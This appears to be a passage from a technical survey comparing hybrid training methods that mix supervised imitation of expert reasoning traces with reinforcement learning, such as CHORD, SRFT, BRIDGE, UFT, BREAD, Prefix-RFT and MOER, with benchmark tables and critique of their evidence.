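In the mathematics experiments, $\mu$ fell from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and stayed there. (The appendix gives 30 steps, which may refer to the much shorter tool-use runs.) The Adam optimizer largely ignores the overall scale of a loss, so the ratio $\mu/(1-\mu)$ determines how strongly imitation influences training. That ratio falls from 9 to 1/19, a factor of 171. At $\mu = 0.5$ the two losses have equal weight, as in the plain sum.

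Other training schemes correspond to other schedules for $\mu$. The two-stage pipeline holds $\mu$ at 1 and then switches it to 0. Methods that alternate between SFT and RL steps raise and lower $\mu$ periodically.

The best schedule for $\mu$ is guaranteed to match or beat the two-stage pipeline only if all other training settings can change along with $\mu$, because only then is the pipeline one of the candidates. A developer who runs two stages picks a learning rate, a batch size and a stopping point for each, and the two learning rates can differ widely, as in the fiftyfold difference above. A search over $\mu$ in a single run with one learning rate does not include that pipeline.

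### Shift, readapt, overfit

A training curve motivates starting the imitation weight high and then lowering it. Zhang and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and measured accuracy on MATH-500 during training. Accuracy fell, rose above its starting level, then dropped slightly. They call these phases shift, readapt and overfit.

They think accuracy falls at first because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already has a settled way of solving problems, which the traces disrupt before the model has learned the new way. As usual with SFT, the model trains on continuing the expert's text but has to continue its own at test time, which makes the fall worse. With more training, the model's solutions come to resemble the traces, so this mismatch shrinks and accuracy recovers. In the last phase, the model overfits the limited set of traces and its solutions become less varied,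 so RL has a narrower range of solutions to learn from.

Ren and colleagues saw a similar dip and recovery on subjects outside mathematics, but without the final decline. The size of the dip probably depends on the model, because an instruction-tuned model has a more established style to lose than a base model such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. CHORD does not remove the dip, since training reward still declined at first and then rose with a decaying $\mu$.

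Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two-stage pipeline is fragile because a developer has to switch to RL at the right moment. They also show that a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with SFT and RL than with RL alone. Their main experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter model, does not support such a strong conclusion.

### How CHORD scored

In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems from OpenR1-Math-220k, which is also the source of LUFFY's smaller training set. They used 5,000 problems with expert traces for SFT and a separate 20,000 for RL, so the model never saw an expert trace for a problem it was practising on. A second loss allows the two sets to differ, which suits a developer who has traces for only a small part of the data.

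They used eight rollouts per problem, allowed up to 16,000 tokens per solution, and kept only problems with integer answers so that the checker would be reliable. They averaged scores over 32 attempts per problem on AIME and eight on AMC.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 20.7 |
| RL alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 24.6 |
| Best SFT checkpoint | 55.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 29.0 |
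| One pass of SFT, then RL | 52.5 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 25.3 |
| Best SFT checkpoint, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 30.6 |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 27.9 |
| CHORD, decaying $\mu$ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 32.3 |

The two-stage pipeline beat RL alone by 6 points when RL started from the best SFT checkpoint, but by less than 1 point when it started after a single pass of SFT. The short SFT stage seems to have left the model in or near the dip. CHORD beat the better pipeline by only 1.7 points on average. Its leads of 1.0 and 1.6 points on the two AIME tests are about what sampling noise can produce with 30 problems each, and Zhang and colleagues mention the high variance of RL runs.

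They did help the baseline by searching over learning rates and numbers of passes for the SFT checkpoint with the best test-set score. But the strongest checkpoint after SFT might not have been the best start for RL. The pipeline also had only 5,000 traces, about a ninth of what the usual LUFFY set-up provides, so the result is weak evidence about how a two-stage run would perform with plentiful expert data.

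A comparison of training rewards over 800 steps suggests that $\mu$ should decline, and not just be small. Fixed values of 0.5 and 0.1 hurt training. A fixed value of 0.02 avoided most of the harm but did not significantly improve on RL alone. The decaying schedule did better than all three fixed values. Zhang and colleagues argue that a constant weight makes the model try to satisfy two different ways of reasoning at once, so it settles into neither.

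Repetition may also contribute. At 64 traces per step, 5,000 traces last about 78 steps, so an 800-step run goes through them about ten times. With the decaying schedule, the heavy imitation ends after two or three passes, about the length of the SFT runs. A fixed weight of 0.5 continues for all ten passes, long enough to make overfitting likely. With 46,000 traces, there would be much less repetition, and a constant weight might be less harmful.

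Zhang and colleagues also tried tying $\mu$ to the average reward $\bar r$ of the rollouts, with $\mu = \max(0, \tau - \bar r)$. With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5, an average reward of 0.2 gives $\mu = 0.3$, and imitation stops once half of the rollouts succeed. This resembles LUFFY's fading advantage, but it applies to the whole run rather than to each problem. On tool-use tasks, this method slightly beat the decaying schedule when $\tau$ was 0.5 but did worse than RL alone when $\tau$ was 0.7, so it replaces one setting that needs tuning with another.

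The decaying version adopts much of DeepSeek-R1's verbose style, partly because $\mu$ weights every expert token equally. A second version holds $\mu$ at 0.1 and gives each token its own weight based on the probability the model already assigns it. This version averaged 32.6 on the same three tests, so a second loss can work without a declining schedule.

### Weights that follow entropy

SRFT has no schedule. Fu and colleagues set the weights at each step from the model's current entropy $H$. The loss has four terms:

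- The SFT loss on the expert trace, with the weight $w_{\mathrm{SFT}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}$.
- An RL loss on the same trace, which joins the group of rollouts as in LUFFY.
- A term that raises the log-probability of correct rollouts, with the weight $w_{+} = 0.1\,e^{H}$.
- A term that lowers the log-probability of failed rollouts, with no entropy weight.

An RL loss reduces to the last two terms when the reward has only two possible values. Raising the log-probability of a correct rollout has the same form as SFT, except that the model wrote the solution itself. The gradient computation treats both entropy weights as constants, so the model cannot lower its loss just by changing its entropy.

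| Entropy $H$ | Weight of the SFT loss | Weight of correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

When the model is nearly certain of each next token, imitation has about four times the weight of the model's own successes, and at $H = 1.5$ the ratio is reversed. The product of the two weights is always 0.05, so one rises only when the other falls.

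The weights partly regulate the model's entropy. Reinforcing correct rollouts lowers entropy, so SRFT reduces the weight on that term when entropy is already low. Training on expert traces tends to raise entropy because they contain tokens to which the model assigned low probability. When entropy is already high, SFT risks destabilizing the model further, so SRFT lowers the SFT weight. Fu and colleagues report that this weighting keeps entropy more stable during training, which helps the model keep improving.

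SRFT uses the expert trace in both the mixed-group term and the SFT term. With LUFFY's shortcut, an expert token with a model probability of 0.01 gets a weight of at most 0.009 in the mixed group. At $H = 0.1$, the SFT term adds 0.45. Low-probability expert tokens therefore get most of their weight from the SFT term, which partly serves the purpose of policy shaping in LUFFY.

However, entropy is a poor guide to whether the model still needs an expert. It is low when a model confidently solves every problem, but also when a model confidently repeats the same mistake, so SRFT gives both models close to the maximum amount of imitation. RL also tends to lower entropy over time, so SRFT's SFT weight may well rise during a run, while CHORD lowers its own on purpose. Both papers report gains, which suggests that neither direction is essential, at least across different starting models.

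In their ablation, Fu and colleagues replaced each entropy weight in turn with a constant 1.0. The average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 59.1 to 55.1 in one case and 56.2 in the other. (The main table of their preprint gives 59.5 for the full method, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.) Replacing a weight with 1.0 also changes its scale, so these drops are not strong evidence that adaptive weights help. The SFT weight can never exceed 0.5, so setting it to 1.0 at least doubles it. The weight on correct rollouts increases almost tenfold when entropy is low. Without a control that used constants near each weight's average, the ablation mainly confirms that a weight of 1 is too high for SFT.

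The 59.1 is not directly comparable to LUFFY's 50.1, because the 59.1 leaves out AIME 2025, one of the hardest of the six benchmarks. LUFFY's published scores on the other five average 55.5. The headline gain of 9.0 points is over earlier models trained with RL alone, so it includes the benefit of having expert traces at all.

Chen and colleagues later ran SRFT on their three models. It scored lower than RL alone on all three and slightly lower than the plain sum on two. They were testing a competitor to their own method, with different models and training data from the original, so these results are weak evidence against the original result. They suggest that the constants 0.5 and 0.1 need tuning for a new set-up.

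### Learning the weight

Chen and colleagues propose BRIDGE, which tries to learn what kind of imitation helps RL. They first circulated it in September 2025. It treats the combination as a bilevel problem, in which one optimization contains another:

$$\max_{w}\ J_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big(\theta^*(w), w\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\max_{\theta} J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta, w).$$

Here $J_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the log-probability of the expert traces and $J_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the expected reward, so higher is better for both. The model's ordinary parameters are $\theta$, and $w$ is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to them. The inner problem finds the $\theta$ that maximizes expected reward for a given $w$. The outer problem chooses $w$ so that the resulting model also assigns high probability to the expert traces.

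An exact solution would require a complete RL run for every candidate adapter. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty for falling short of the best achievable reward, and estimate that best reward with a second copy of the parameters, $\hat\theta$, trained by RL only. With a fixed mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, each iteration has three updates:

1. The main parameters $\theta$ take a step on $(1-\lambda)J_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda J_{\mathrm{RL}}$.
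2. The copy $\hat\theta$ takes a step on $J_{\mathrm{RL}}$ alone.
3. The adapter $w$ takes a step that increases
$$(1-\lambda)\,J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta, w) + \lambda\big[J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta, w) - J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\hat\theta, w)\big].$$

The first update is CHORD's loss with a constant $\mu = 1-\lambda$. Only the third update is new. The difference in brackets, which Chen and colleagues call the cooperative gain, is how much more reward the model receives with imitation than without it. After training, they merge the adapter into the model, so the adapter adds no computation at inference.

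BRIDGE applies the full SFT gradient to the main parameters at a fixed weight, whether a trace is useful or harmful, and the adapter only changes the model at which that gradient is computed. Because both copies share the adapter, changes to $w$ can also increase the cooperative gain by making the RL-only copy worse. The paper's text defines $\hat\theta$ as one RL step ahead of the current model, but its pseudocode maintains $\hat\theta$ as a separate copy, so anyone who reimplements BRIDGE will have to choose between the two.

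| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 32.2 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 32.2 | 18.9 | 45.5 |
| LUFFY | 32.4 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| SRFT | 31.1 | 19.0 | 39.8 |
| CHORD | 32.5 | 20.8 | 45.9 |
| BRIDGE | 36.0 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

BRIDGE has the highest average on all three models, but much of its lead comes from small tests. Chen and colleagues scored a single answer per problem, even on AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). On Qwen3-8B-Base, BRIDGE solved four more AMC problems and one more AIME problem than CHORD, and those five problems account for about two thirds of its 4-point lead in average score. On the larger MATH-500, the two-stage pipeline scored 80.4 and BRIDGE scored 79.0.

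The limit on response length may also have hurt the baselines. Chen and colleagues capped responses at 4,000 tokens for Qwen2.5-3B and 6,000 for the other two models. DeepSeek-R1's traces are often longer, so a model that had learned to imitate them could reach the limit before giving an answer.

When Chen and colleagues switched off the adapter's update on Qwen3-8B-Base, the average dropped from 49.9 to 40.3, close to the plain sum's 40.1. The adapter clearly matters in their experiment, but its objective also contains an ordinary SFT term, so the drop does not show that the cooperative gain is responsible. To test this, they would have had to train an adapter on the SFT term alone.

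BRIDGE and RL alone were also compared using a simulated faulty checker, which flipped each reward with a fixed probability. With 20% of rewards flipped, RL alone fell from 32.2 to 13.9 on Qwen2.5-3B, slightly below the untrained model, while BRIDGE fell only from 36.0 to 32.9. Checker errors don't affect expert traces, so other hybrids might hold up as well, but the test didn't include them.

Despite its extra copy, BRIDGE took 6.9 hours to train on the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 6.1 for RL alone and 12.3 for the two-stage pipeline, whose rollouts were longer. On the 8-billion-parameter model it was the fastest of the three, at 33.5 hours, but it used about a third more memory than RL alone. Chen and colleagues expect the extra copy to account for most of the memory use at 70 billion parameters and above.

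AMFT, published in August 2025, keeps a single weight $\mu$ and learns it with a meta-gradient, the derivative of later performance with respect to a training setting. In the simplest version, the model takes one step of size $\alpha$ on CHORD's loss, which leads to new parameters $\theta'$ with a held-out reward of $U(\theta')$. Then

$$\frac{dU}{d\mu} = \alpha\,\nabla U(\theta')\cdot\big(\nabla L_{\mathrm{RL}} - \nabla L_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big).$$

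A step that reduces a loss moves against its gradient, so the derivative is positive when an SFT step would raise the held-out reward more than an RL step would. The controller increases $\mu$ in that case and reduces it otherwise. AMFT also uses entropy to keep this process stable.

Zhang and colleagues found that SFT lowers accuracy before raising it. If that pattern is typical, a controller that looks only a step or so ahead would cut back on imitation during the dip and never reach the recovery. The same concern applies to BRIDGE's cooperative gain, which also compares models as they are now. A fixed schedule such as CHORD's cannot react to the model, but this also means that the dip would not make it cut back on imitation.

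LAPO, from May 2026, replaces the weighting of losses with an average of two sets of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. This is equivalent to multiplying each token's two probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A token with a probability near zero under either set therefore stays unlikely. For example, if one set gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives them 0.5 each, the result is about 0.91 and 0.09, whereas averaging the probabilities would give 0.745 and 0.255.

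## Starting rollouts from part of an expert trace

LUFFY and the weighted losses train the model on complete expert traces. Other methods give it only the first part of a trace, called the prefix or hint, let it write the rest, and reward the result if the final answer is correct. The expert's steps bring the model closer to the answer, so it solves hard problems often enough to give RL correct rollouts to reinforce.

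Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3. It then solves the whole problem 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2% of the time. If the expert supplies the first three steps, the model has only two left and succeeds 0.3² = 9% of the time.

| Expert steps given | One rollout succeeds | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.81% | 6% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 20% |
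| 3 | 9% | 53% |
| 4 | 30% | 94% |

*BREAD* uses the same argument to motivate working backwards. A model that first practises the last step, then the last two, and so on only has to get one new step right at a time. If each step has a 0.3 chance of success, a new step takes about three attempts, whereas solving the whole problem takes about 410.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots accuracy against prefix length for five hard problems. Accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped. A prefix that stops just before that idea is nearly useless, so a method needs a good way to choose the length. It must also specify whether to train the model to write the prefix, since the model gets no prefix at test time.

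### Hints that shrink on a schedule

*UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) starts by showing the model most of a solution and gradually shows less. It draws the number of sentences in each hint, up to five, from a binomial distribution. The success probability $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.05 along a cosine curve over the first 300 steps, and the last 200 steps use no hints. At $p = 0.5$, with a maximum of five sentences, a hint has two or three sentences 62% of the time and occasionally none or all five. Sampling the hint length makes the change gradual, whereas cutting every hint by a fixed amount at set times made training less stable.

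UFT also trains the model to imitate the hint, by adding the hint's log-probability, with a weight of 0.001, to the RL objective for the part the model writes. In an ablation on small models, training with shrinking hints but without this term did worse than SFT followed by RL, and adding the term closed the gap.

The table gives averages over nine tests for models trained on an arithmetic game, competition mathematics and logic puzzles. R³, a method from 2024, also starts from hints but draws their length uniformly throughout training.

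| Model | RL alone | SFT, then RL | R³ | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.1 | 11.7 | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | 17.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

UFT did best on three of the five models and came close to RL on Qwen2.5-3B. The two-stage results are weak evidence about pipelines that use DeepSeek-R1's traces, because Liu and colleagues used short human-written solutions. On Qwen2.5-3B, SFT on those solutions lowered the average from 17.1 to 15.3 before RL began.

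### What UFT's theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues also prove that hints can make learning exponentially cheaper. They picture a problem as a tree in which a solution takes $H$ steps and each step offers $B$ options, so there are $B^H$ complete solutions. For any RL algorithm without hints, some tree exists on which it must try at least $B^H/4$ complete solutions to reach a 50% success rate. Their version of UFT needs only on the order of

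$$\frac{B\,H^5(\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

complete solutions, where $\Delta$ is the gap in reward between the best outcome and the next best. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The hints come from an optimal solution.
- The policy is a table with separate parameters for every node of the tree, so learning at one node changes nothing elsewhere.
- The imitation weight stays below a limit that shrinks roughly as $1/H^2$.
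- The algorithm draws hint lengths uniformly throughout, tries every option at each node on its path, and returns the best policy from the whole run. The practical version of UFT does none of this.

The lower bound describes a worst case in which nothing indicates the right branch, but a pretrained model starts with good guesses. The constants in the formal guarantee are also large. With two options per step and a uniform starting policy, the guarantee improves on $B^H/4$ only when there are about 50 steps or more.

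The theorem compares UFT with RL that has no expert data. In this setting the expert's path is the answer, so SFT could solve the tree by memorizing that path. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use expert traces on long problems, but not to prefer UFT to the two-stage pipeline.

### Fitting the prefix to the problem

A schedule gives the same expected amount of help on easy and hard problems. *BREAD* instead searches for a suitable hint for each problem:

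1. The model writes an ordinary group of rollouts. If enough of them succeed, training uses that group.
2. Otherwise, the model receives the first half of the expert trace and writes a new group.
3. If every rollout fails, the hint gets longer. If every rollout succeeds, it gets shorter. The search halves the remaining range each time and stops when the group's success rate falls within a chosen range.
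4. GRPO updates the model on the tokens it wrote, leaving out the hint.

All rollouts in the final group start from the same hint, so their advantages compare attempts at an equally difficult task. The search takes a lot of compute because each try requires another group of rollouts, and a trace divided into 16 parts can need four tries. Still, *BREAD* reports about 75% less training compute than GRPO because the model needs fewer updates and rollouts overall. It matched or beat SFT followed by GRPO while using about 20% of the tokens in the correct traces.

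The paper's theory covers a small model that cannot imitate its expert. The task is to walk along a line from position 0 to position $K$. The expert gets there in $T$ long jumps, but the small model can only move one place left or right, at first at random. It learns nothing from SFT because it cannot make the jumps. Starting from 0, it needs on the order of $K^2$ moves, but if it starts from the expert's stopping points and joins up the short walks between them, it needs only about $K^2/T$. For $K = 100$ and $T = 25$, that is roughly 400 moves instead of 10,000.

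The proof uses a variant of BREAD that memorizes successful endings, so it doesn't show that gradient training would behave the same way. Its assumption about SFT is extreme but has some basis. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 1,000 difficult questions, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 25.8% to 12.1%.

Su, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization*, fit the search into a single group of eight rollouts. Their method, TRAPO, gives longer prefixes only while the average reward so far stays low:

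| Rollouts | Average reward that triggers a prefix | Share of the trace given |
|---|---|---|
| First four | none | 0% |
| Next two | below 0.5 | 20% |
| Next one | below 0.7 | 50% |
| Last one | below 0.9 | 100% |

If the average success rate of the earlier rollouts is high enough, the model works without a prefix. Six successes out of seven give an average of 0.86, which is too low, so the complete expert trace fills the last place unless all seven earlier rollouts are correct. TRAPO therefore uses complete traces about as often as they are useful in LUFFY, and adds up to three partial ones. It needs no extra rollouts, but it generates its rollouts in up to four rounds, which makes parallel generation less efficient.

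TRAPO applies an SFT loss to the expert prefix and RL to what the model writes. The SFT loss limits the weight of improbable tokens. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TRAPO beat RL alone by 6.2 points and SFT followed by RL by 2.3, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. With an ordinary SFT loss, the model scored more than 18 points below RL alone. The method may be fragile even with the limit, since it collapsed when Zhong and colleagues reran it.

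### Imitating only the uncertain tokens

*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prefix-RFT, in which the model writes seven rollouts from the problem alone and an eighth that continues a prefix of an expert trace. All eight form one GRPO group, and the prefix gets the same advantage as the model's continuation. If only the eighth rollout succeeds, its prefix and continuation both get an advantage of +0.875, as a complete expert trace would in LUFFY.

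Unlike a complete expert trace, a guided rollout can fail. If it fails and three of the other seven rollouts succeed, its advantage is −0.375, and the update lowers the probability of the expert's tokens even though the expert made no mistake.

The method draws the prefix length uniformly between a lower limit and 95% of the trace. The lower limit falls from 95% to 5% over 500 steps, so the average prefix shrinks from 95% of the trace to half. Drawing lengths from the full range throughout training worked less well.

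Within the prefix, Prefix-RFT trains only on the 20% of tokens where the model's next-token entropy is highest. The model's first choice matched the expert's token only 30% of the time on these tokens, compared with 99.9% on the 20% with the lowest entropy, where there was almost nothing to learn. The highest-entropy tokens account for 78% of the gradient from the prefix. The filter also removes tokens where the model confidently predicts something different from the expert, because imitating those would change the model abruptly.

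Huang and colleagues tested this choice on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Use of the prefix | Average |
|---|---|
| No prefix (RL alone) | 45.5 |
| One guided rollout, no training on its prefix | 45.4 |
| One guided rollout, training on all prefix tokens | 45.7 |
| Constant weight of 0.001 on prefix tokens, similar to UFT | 45.5 |
| One guided rollout, training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy | 51.8 |
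| All eight rollouts from one prefix, no training on it | 33.8 |

(The paper prints 43.8 for the constant weight, but the six scores in that row average 45.5.)

In this experiment, guidance alone did not improve the score, and imitating every token added almost nothing. The whole 6-point gain came from choosing the right tokens to imitate. The full method also beat the published scores of LUFFY (50.1) and SFT followed by RL (48.2). However, when Zhong and colleagues reran the full method, they got only 44.3, close to the variants that gave little or no improvement here, so the gain may depend on details that are hard to reproduce.

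With 2,048 samples per problem, Prefix-RFT also solved two more problems than RL alone on each 30-problem AIME set, 2024 and 2025, while LUFFY solved no more than RL alone.

The method also worked with little data or a weaker expert. When Huang and colleagues cut the training set for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to about 450 problems, the average score fell from 41.1 to 37.6, compared with 30.0 for RL alone. With traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average score was 39.8.

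### Replacing a failed finish with the full trace

MOER, the method that Zhong and colleagues propose, deals with guided rollouts that fail. It processes each problem as follows:

1. It separates the expert's reasoning from the final written solution and keeps the first fraction $r$ of the reasoning as a prefix.
2. The model writes ordinary rollouts from the problem alone, seven in LUFFY's standard set-up, and one finish that continues from the prefix.
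3. The checker scores the finish. If it is correct, the prefix and finish together join the group. If it is wrong, the complete expert trace takes their place. Zhong and colleagues call this selective rollback.
4. The group's average reward determines the advantages, and the model takes a gradient step.

Rollback requires no extra generation because the complete trace is already in the dataset. The prefix fraction at step $s$ of $S$ is

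$$r(s) = \begin{cases} r_{\max} & s < s_{\mathrm{warm}} \\[4pt] r_{\min} + \dfrac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{2}\left[1+\cos\left(\pi\,\dfrac{s-s_{\mathrm{warm}}}{S-s_{\mathrm{warm}}}\right)\right] & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $r_{\max} = 1$, $r_{\min} = 0.1$ and $s_{\mathrm{warm}} = 50$. For the first 50 steps the model sees all of the expert's reasoning and writes only the final solution. Halfway through the decay it sees 55%, and at the end 10%.

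Because of rollback, the expert's actual share falls more slowly than the scheduled share $r$. If a fraction $q$ of finishes fail, the average share is $r + q(1-r)$, which is 58% at $r = 0.4$ and $q = 0.3$. On a problem where every finish fails, the model keeps receiving the complete trace, as in LUFFY. The model therefore imitates the expert more on difficult problems, even though the schedule is the same for all of them.

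The objective, which training maximizes, treats the two kinds of solution separately:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z}\big[J_{\mathrm{on}}(\theta) + \alpha\,J_{\mathrm{off}}(\theta)\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

Here $J_{\mathrm{on}}$ is the clipped GRPO objective on the ordinary rollouts, and $Z$ is the number of tokens in the group. $J_{\mathrm{off}}$ applies a softened form of SFT, scaled by the advantage, to both the prefix and the finish. The guided solution is always correct, so its advantage is never negative and the update never pushes the model away from the expert's tokens.

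Zhong and colleagues built the method up from their own rerun of LUFFY on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Version | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three out-of-distribution benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 48.4 | 57.3 |
| LUFFY with MOER's objective | 48.6 | 58.3 |
| MOER without rollback | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| MOER with the finish trained as on-policy | 48.9 | 58.7 |
| Full MOER | 49.1 | 59.0 |
| MOER's objective, with a complete trace replacing one failed rollout | 47.1 | 57.7 |

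Rollback contributes the most, 2.9 points on mathematics. Without it, the guided rollouts eventually stopped succeeding, entropy exploded and training collapsed. The score of 46.2 without rollback comes from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so it understates the harm of removing rollback.

The evidence that the prefixes themselves help is much weaker. With the same objective, MOER scored 49.1 using prefixes and 48.6 using complete traces, a difference that could easily come from variation between training runs. MOER also tied with LUFFY at 38.1 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and led it by 1.1 points on a 14-billion-parameter model. Its 49.1 is only slightly above the 48.2 listed for SFT followed by RL. That 48.2 exactly matches the score in earlier papers, so it probably didn't come from a new run.

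### Is the finish on-policy?

The model writes the rest of the solution after the expert's part, so Prefix-RFT and TRAPO train on the rest as on-policy data. Zhong and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because the model would rarely have reached the end of the expert's part without help.

The size of the mismatch is easy to calculate. Starting from the problem alone, the model would produce the combined solution with probability

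$$\pi_\theta(\text{prefix} \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(\text{finish} \mid x, \text{prefix}).$$

During guided training the prefix is supplied, so only the second factor applies. Correcting for this would require multiplying by the first factor, which is about 10⁻⁴⁶ for a 1,000-token prefix if each token has probability 0.9. GRPO's importance ratio does not include this factor, because it compares the current and old models on the same preceding text. The ratio is therefore close to 1 however unlikely that text is.

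Rollback adds a selection bias because MOER keeps only correct finishes. Zhong and colleagues also measured token probabilities, which were substantially lower in the finishes than in ordinary rollouts. When they trained on the finishes as on-policy data, the model's solutions became excessively long late in training.

Whether the finish counts as off-policy depends on the goal. If completing a partly solved problem is a training task in its own right, the finish is on-policy for that task. BREAD's group of rollouts from one hint fits this view. If the goal is only to solve problems from the beginning, the finish is off-policy, as Zhong and colleagues argue. Their remedy limits the influence of improbable tokens but does not correct the mismatch. It added only 0.2 points on mathematics, and its main benefit seems to be stability.

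### Do the gains carry over to problems without a prefix?

PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, treats a problem with a prefix as a separate training problem and never trains on the prefix tokens. Its prefixes come mainly from the model's own rare correct solutions. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that their Llama-3.1-8B model had failed to solve in 512 attempts, then kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals.

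Setlur and colleagues tested transfer in a separate experiment that trained only on prefixed problems. Accuracy rose first on problems with prefixes about as long as those used in training, then on problems with shorter prefixes, and eventually on problems with no prefix. They call this back-generalization. It was slower when training used only very long prefixes, but the gain was still measurable after 800 steps.

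On one problem, about 90% of the model's solutions to the prefixed versions initially mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, because more than half of the prefixes did. With training, the model largely switched to a theorem by Dirichlet, which it had used less than 2% of the time, so it did not just learn to reproduce the prefixes. Its solutions without a prefix changed in the same way. The detailed analysis covers only two problems, but it suggests that solving problems with and without a prefix share much of what the model learns. The table-based policy in UFT's theorem could not transfer anything between the two tasks this way.

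In the main experiment, PrefixRL reached the same training reward as SFT followed by RL with half the compute, including the compute used to find the correct solutions. Compared with that baseline, its final accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 points higher, and it improved pass@1 on AIME 2025 by 12%. The baseline's SFT stage used only about 1,000 traces, few enough to cause a sharp loss of entropy, so a pipeline with more expert data might do better.

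Setlur and colleagues prove that a model that does best on the combined objective also does best on the original problems. The proof assumes that every trace is correct and that some model in the class being trained can reproduce all of them. Their bound on how far training falls short depends on the distance between the starting model and the source of the traces. If the starting model itself finds each solution within $R$ attempts, that distance grows only with $\log R$. A stronger expert could be much further from the starting model, although prefixes from Qwen3-4B worked about as well for Llama as its own prefixes did.

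These results seem to contradict Prefix-RFT's finding that guidance without imitation added nothing. The starting models probably explain much of the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to learn long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's traces, whereas Setlur and colleagues had already trained Llama on long reasoning traces before their experiments. UFT's ablation is consistent with this explanation, since its small models needed imitation as well as hints. Leaving the prefix out of the loss is therefore reasonable for a model that can already reason at length. A base model probably needs to imitate the traces too, either during RL or in an earlier SFT stage.

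### Rewarding each step instead of the answer

A prefix still leaves the model without a signal if it never reaches the right answer. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, remove this requirement by rewarding the next step. They split an expert solution into numbered steps and show the model the problem and all steps up to a certain point. The model first writes its own reasoning, which receives no score, and then the next step. The reward is the similarity between its step and the expert's:

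$$R = \frac{2M}{|S_1| + |S_2|},$$

where $|S_1|$ and $|S_2|$ are the lengths of the two steps and $M$ is the total length of their matching passages. For steps of 80 and 100 characters with 60 characters in common, the reward is 0.67. An output in the wrong format gets −1. GRPO then compares rollouts as usual, and it can learn from a group in which every step is wrong as long as some are closer to the expert's than others.

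The reward measures how closely a step's wording matches the expert's, so a valid step that takes a different approach can score badly. The free reasoning before each step reduces this problem, because the model can reach the expert's step in its own way.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The table averages seven scores from four mathematics benchmarks:

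| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on full reasoning traces | 16.6 |
| SFT on final solutions, then RL | 17.4 |
| RL alone | 24.5 |
| R³ | 26.6 |
| Step rewards | 26.9 |
| Step rewards, then RL | 28.3 |

The paper gives an average of 27.6 for step rewards alone, but the seven scores average 26.9. Step rewards alone therefore did about as well as R³, which rewards only the final answer. A similarity reward for the whole solution at once scored 25.9, so dividing the solution into steps helped modestly.

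Training with step rewards and then with ordinary RL gave the best result, so the method works more as a replacement for SFT in a two-stage pipeline than as a single-stage hybrid. The method also helps where full RL is slow, as in software repair, because scoring a step does not require running the code. Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 134,000 steps from 5,000 expert attempts. Given the files that needed changing, it fixed 14.8% of the issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 8.4% for a model trained with SFT from the same starting point.

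## Switching between imitation and reinforcement learning by problem

The hybrids described so far usually train on both an expert solution and the model's own attempts at the same problem. A switching method picks one of the two for each problem, usually based on how many of the model's attempts were correct.

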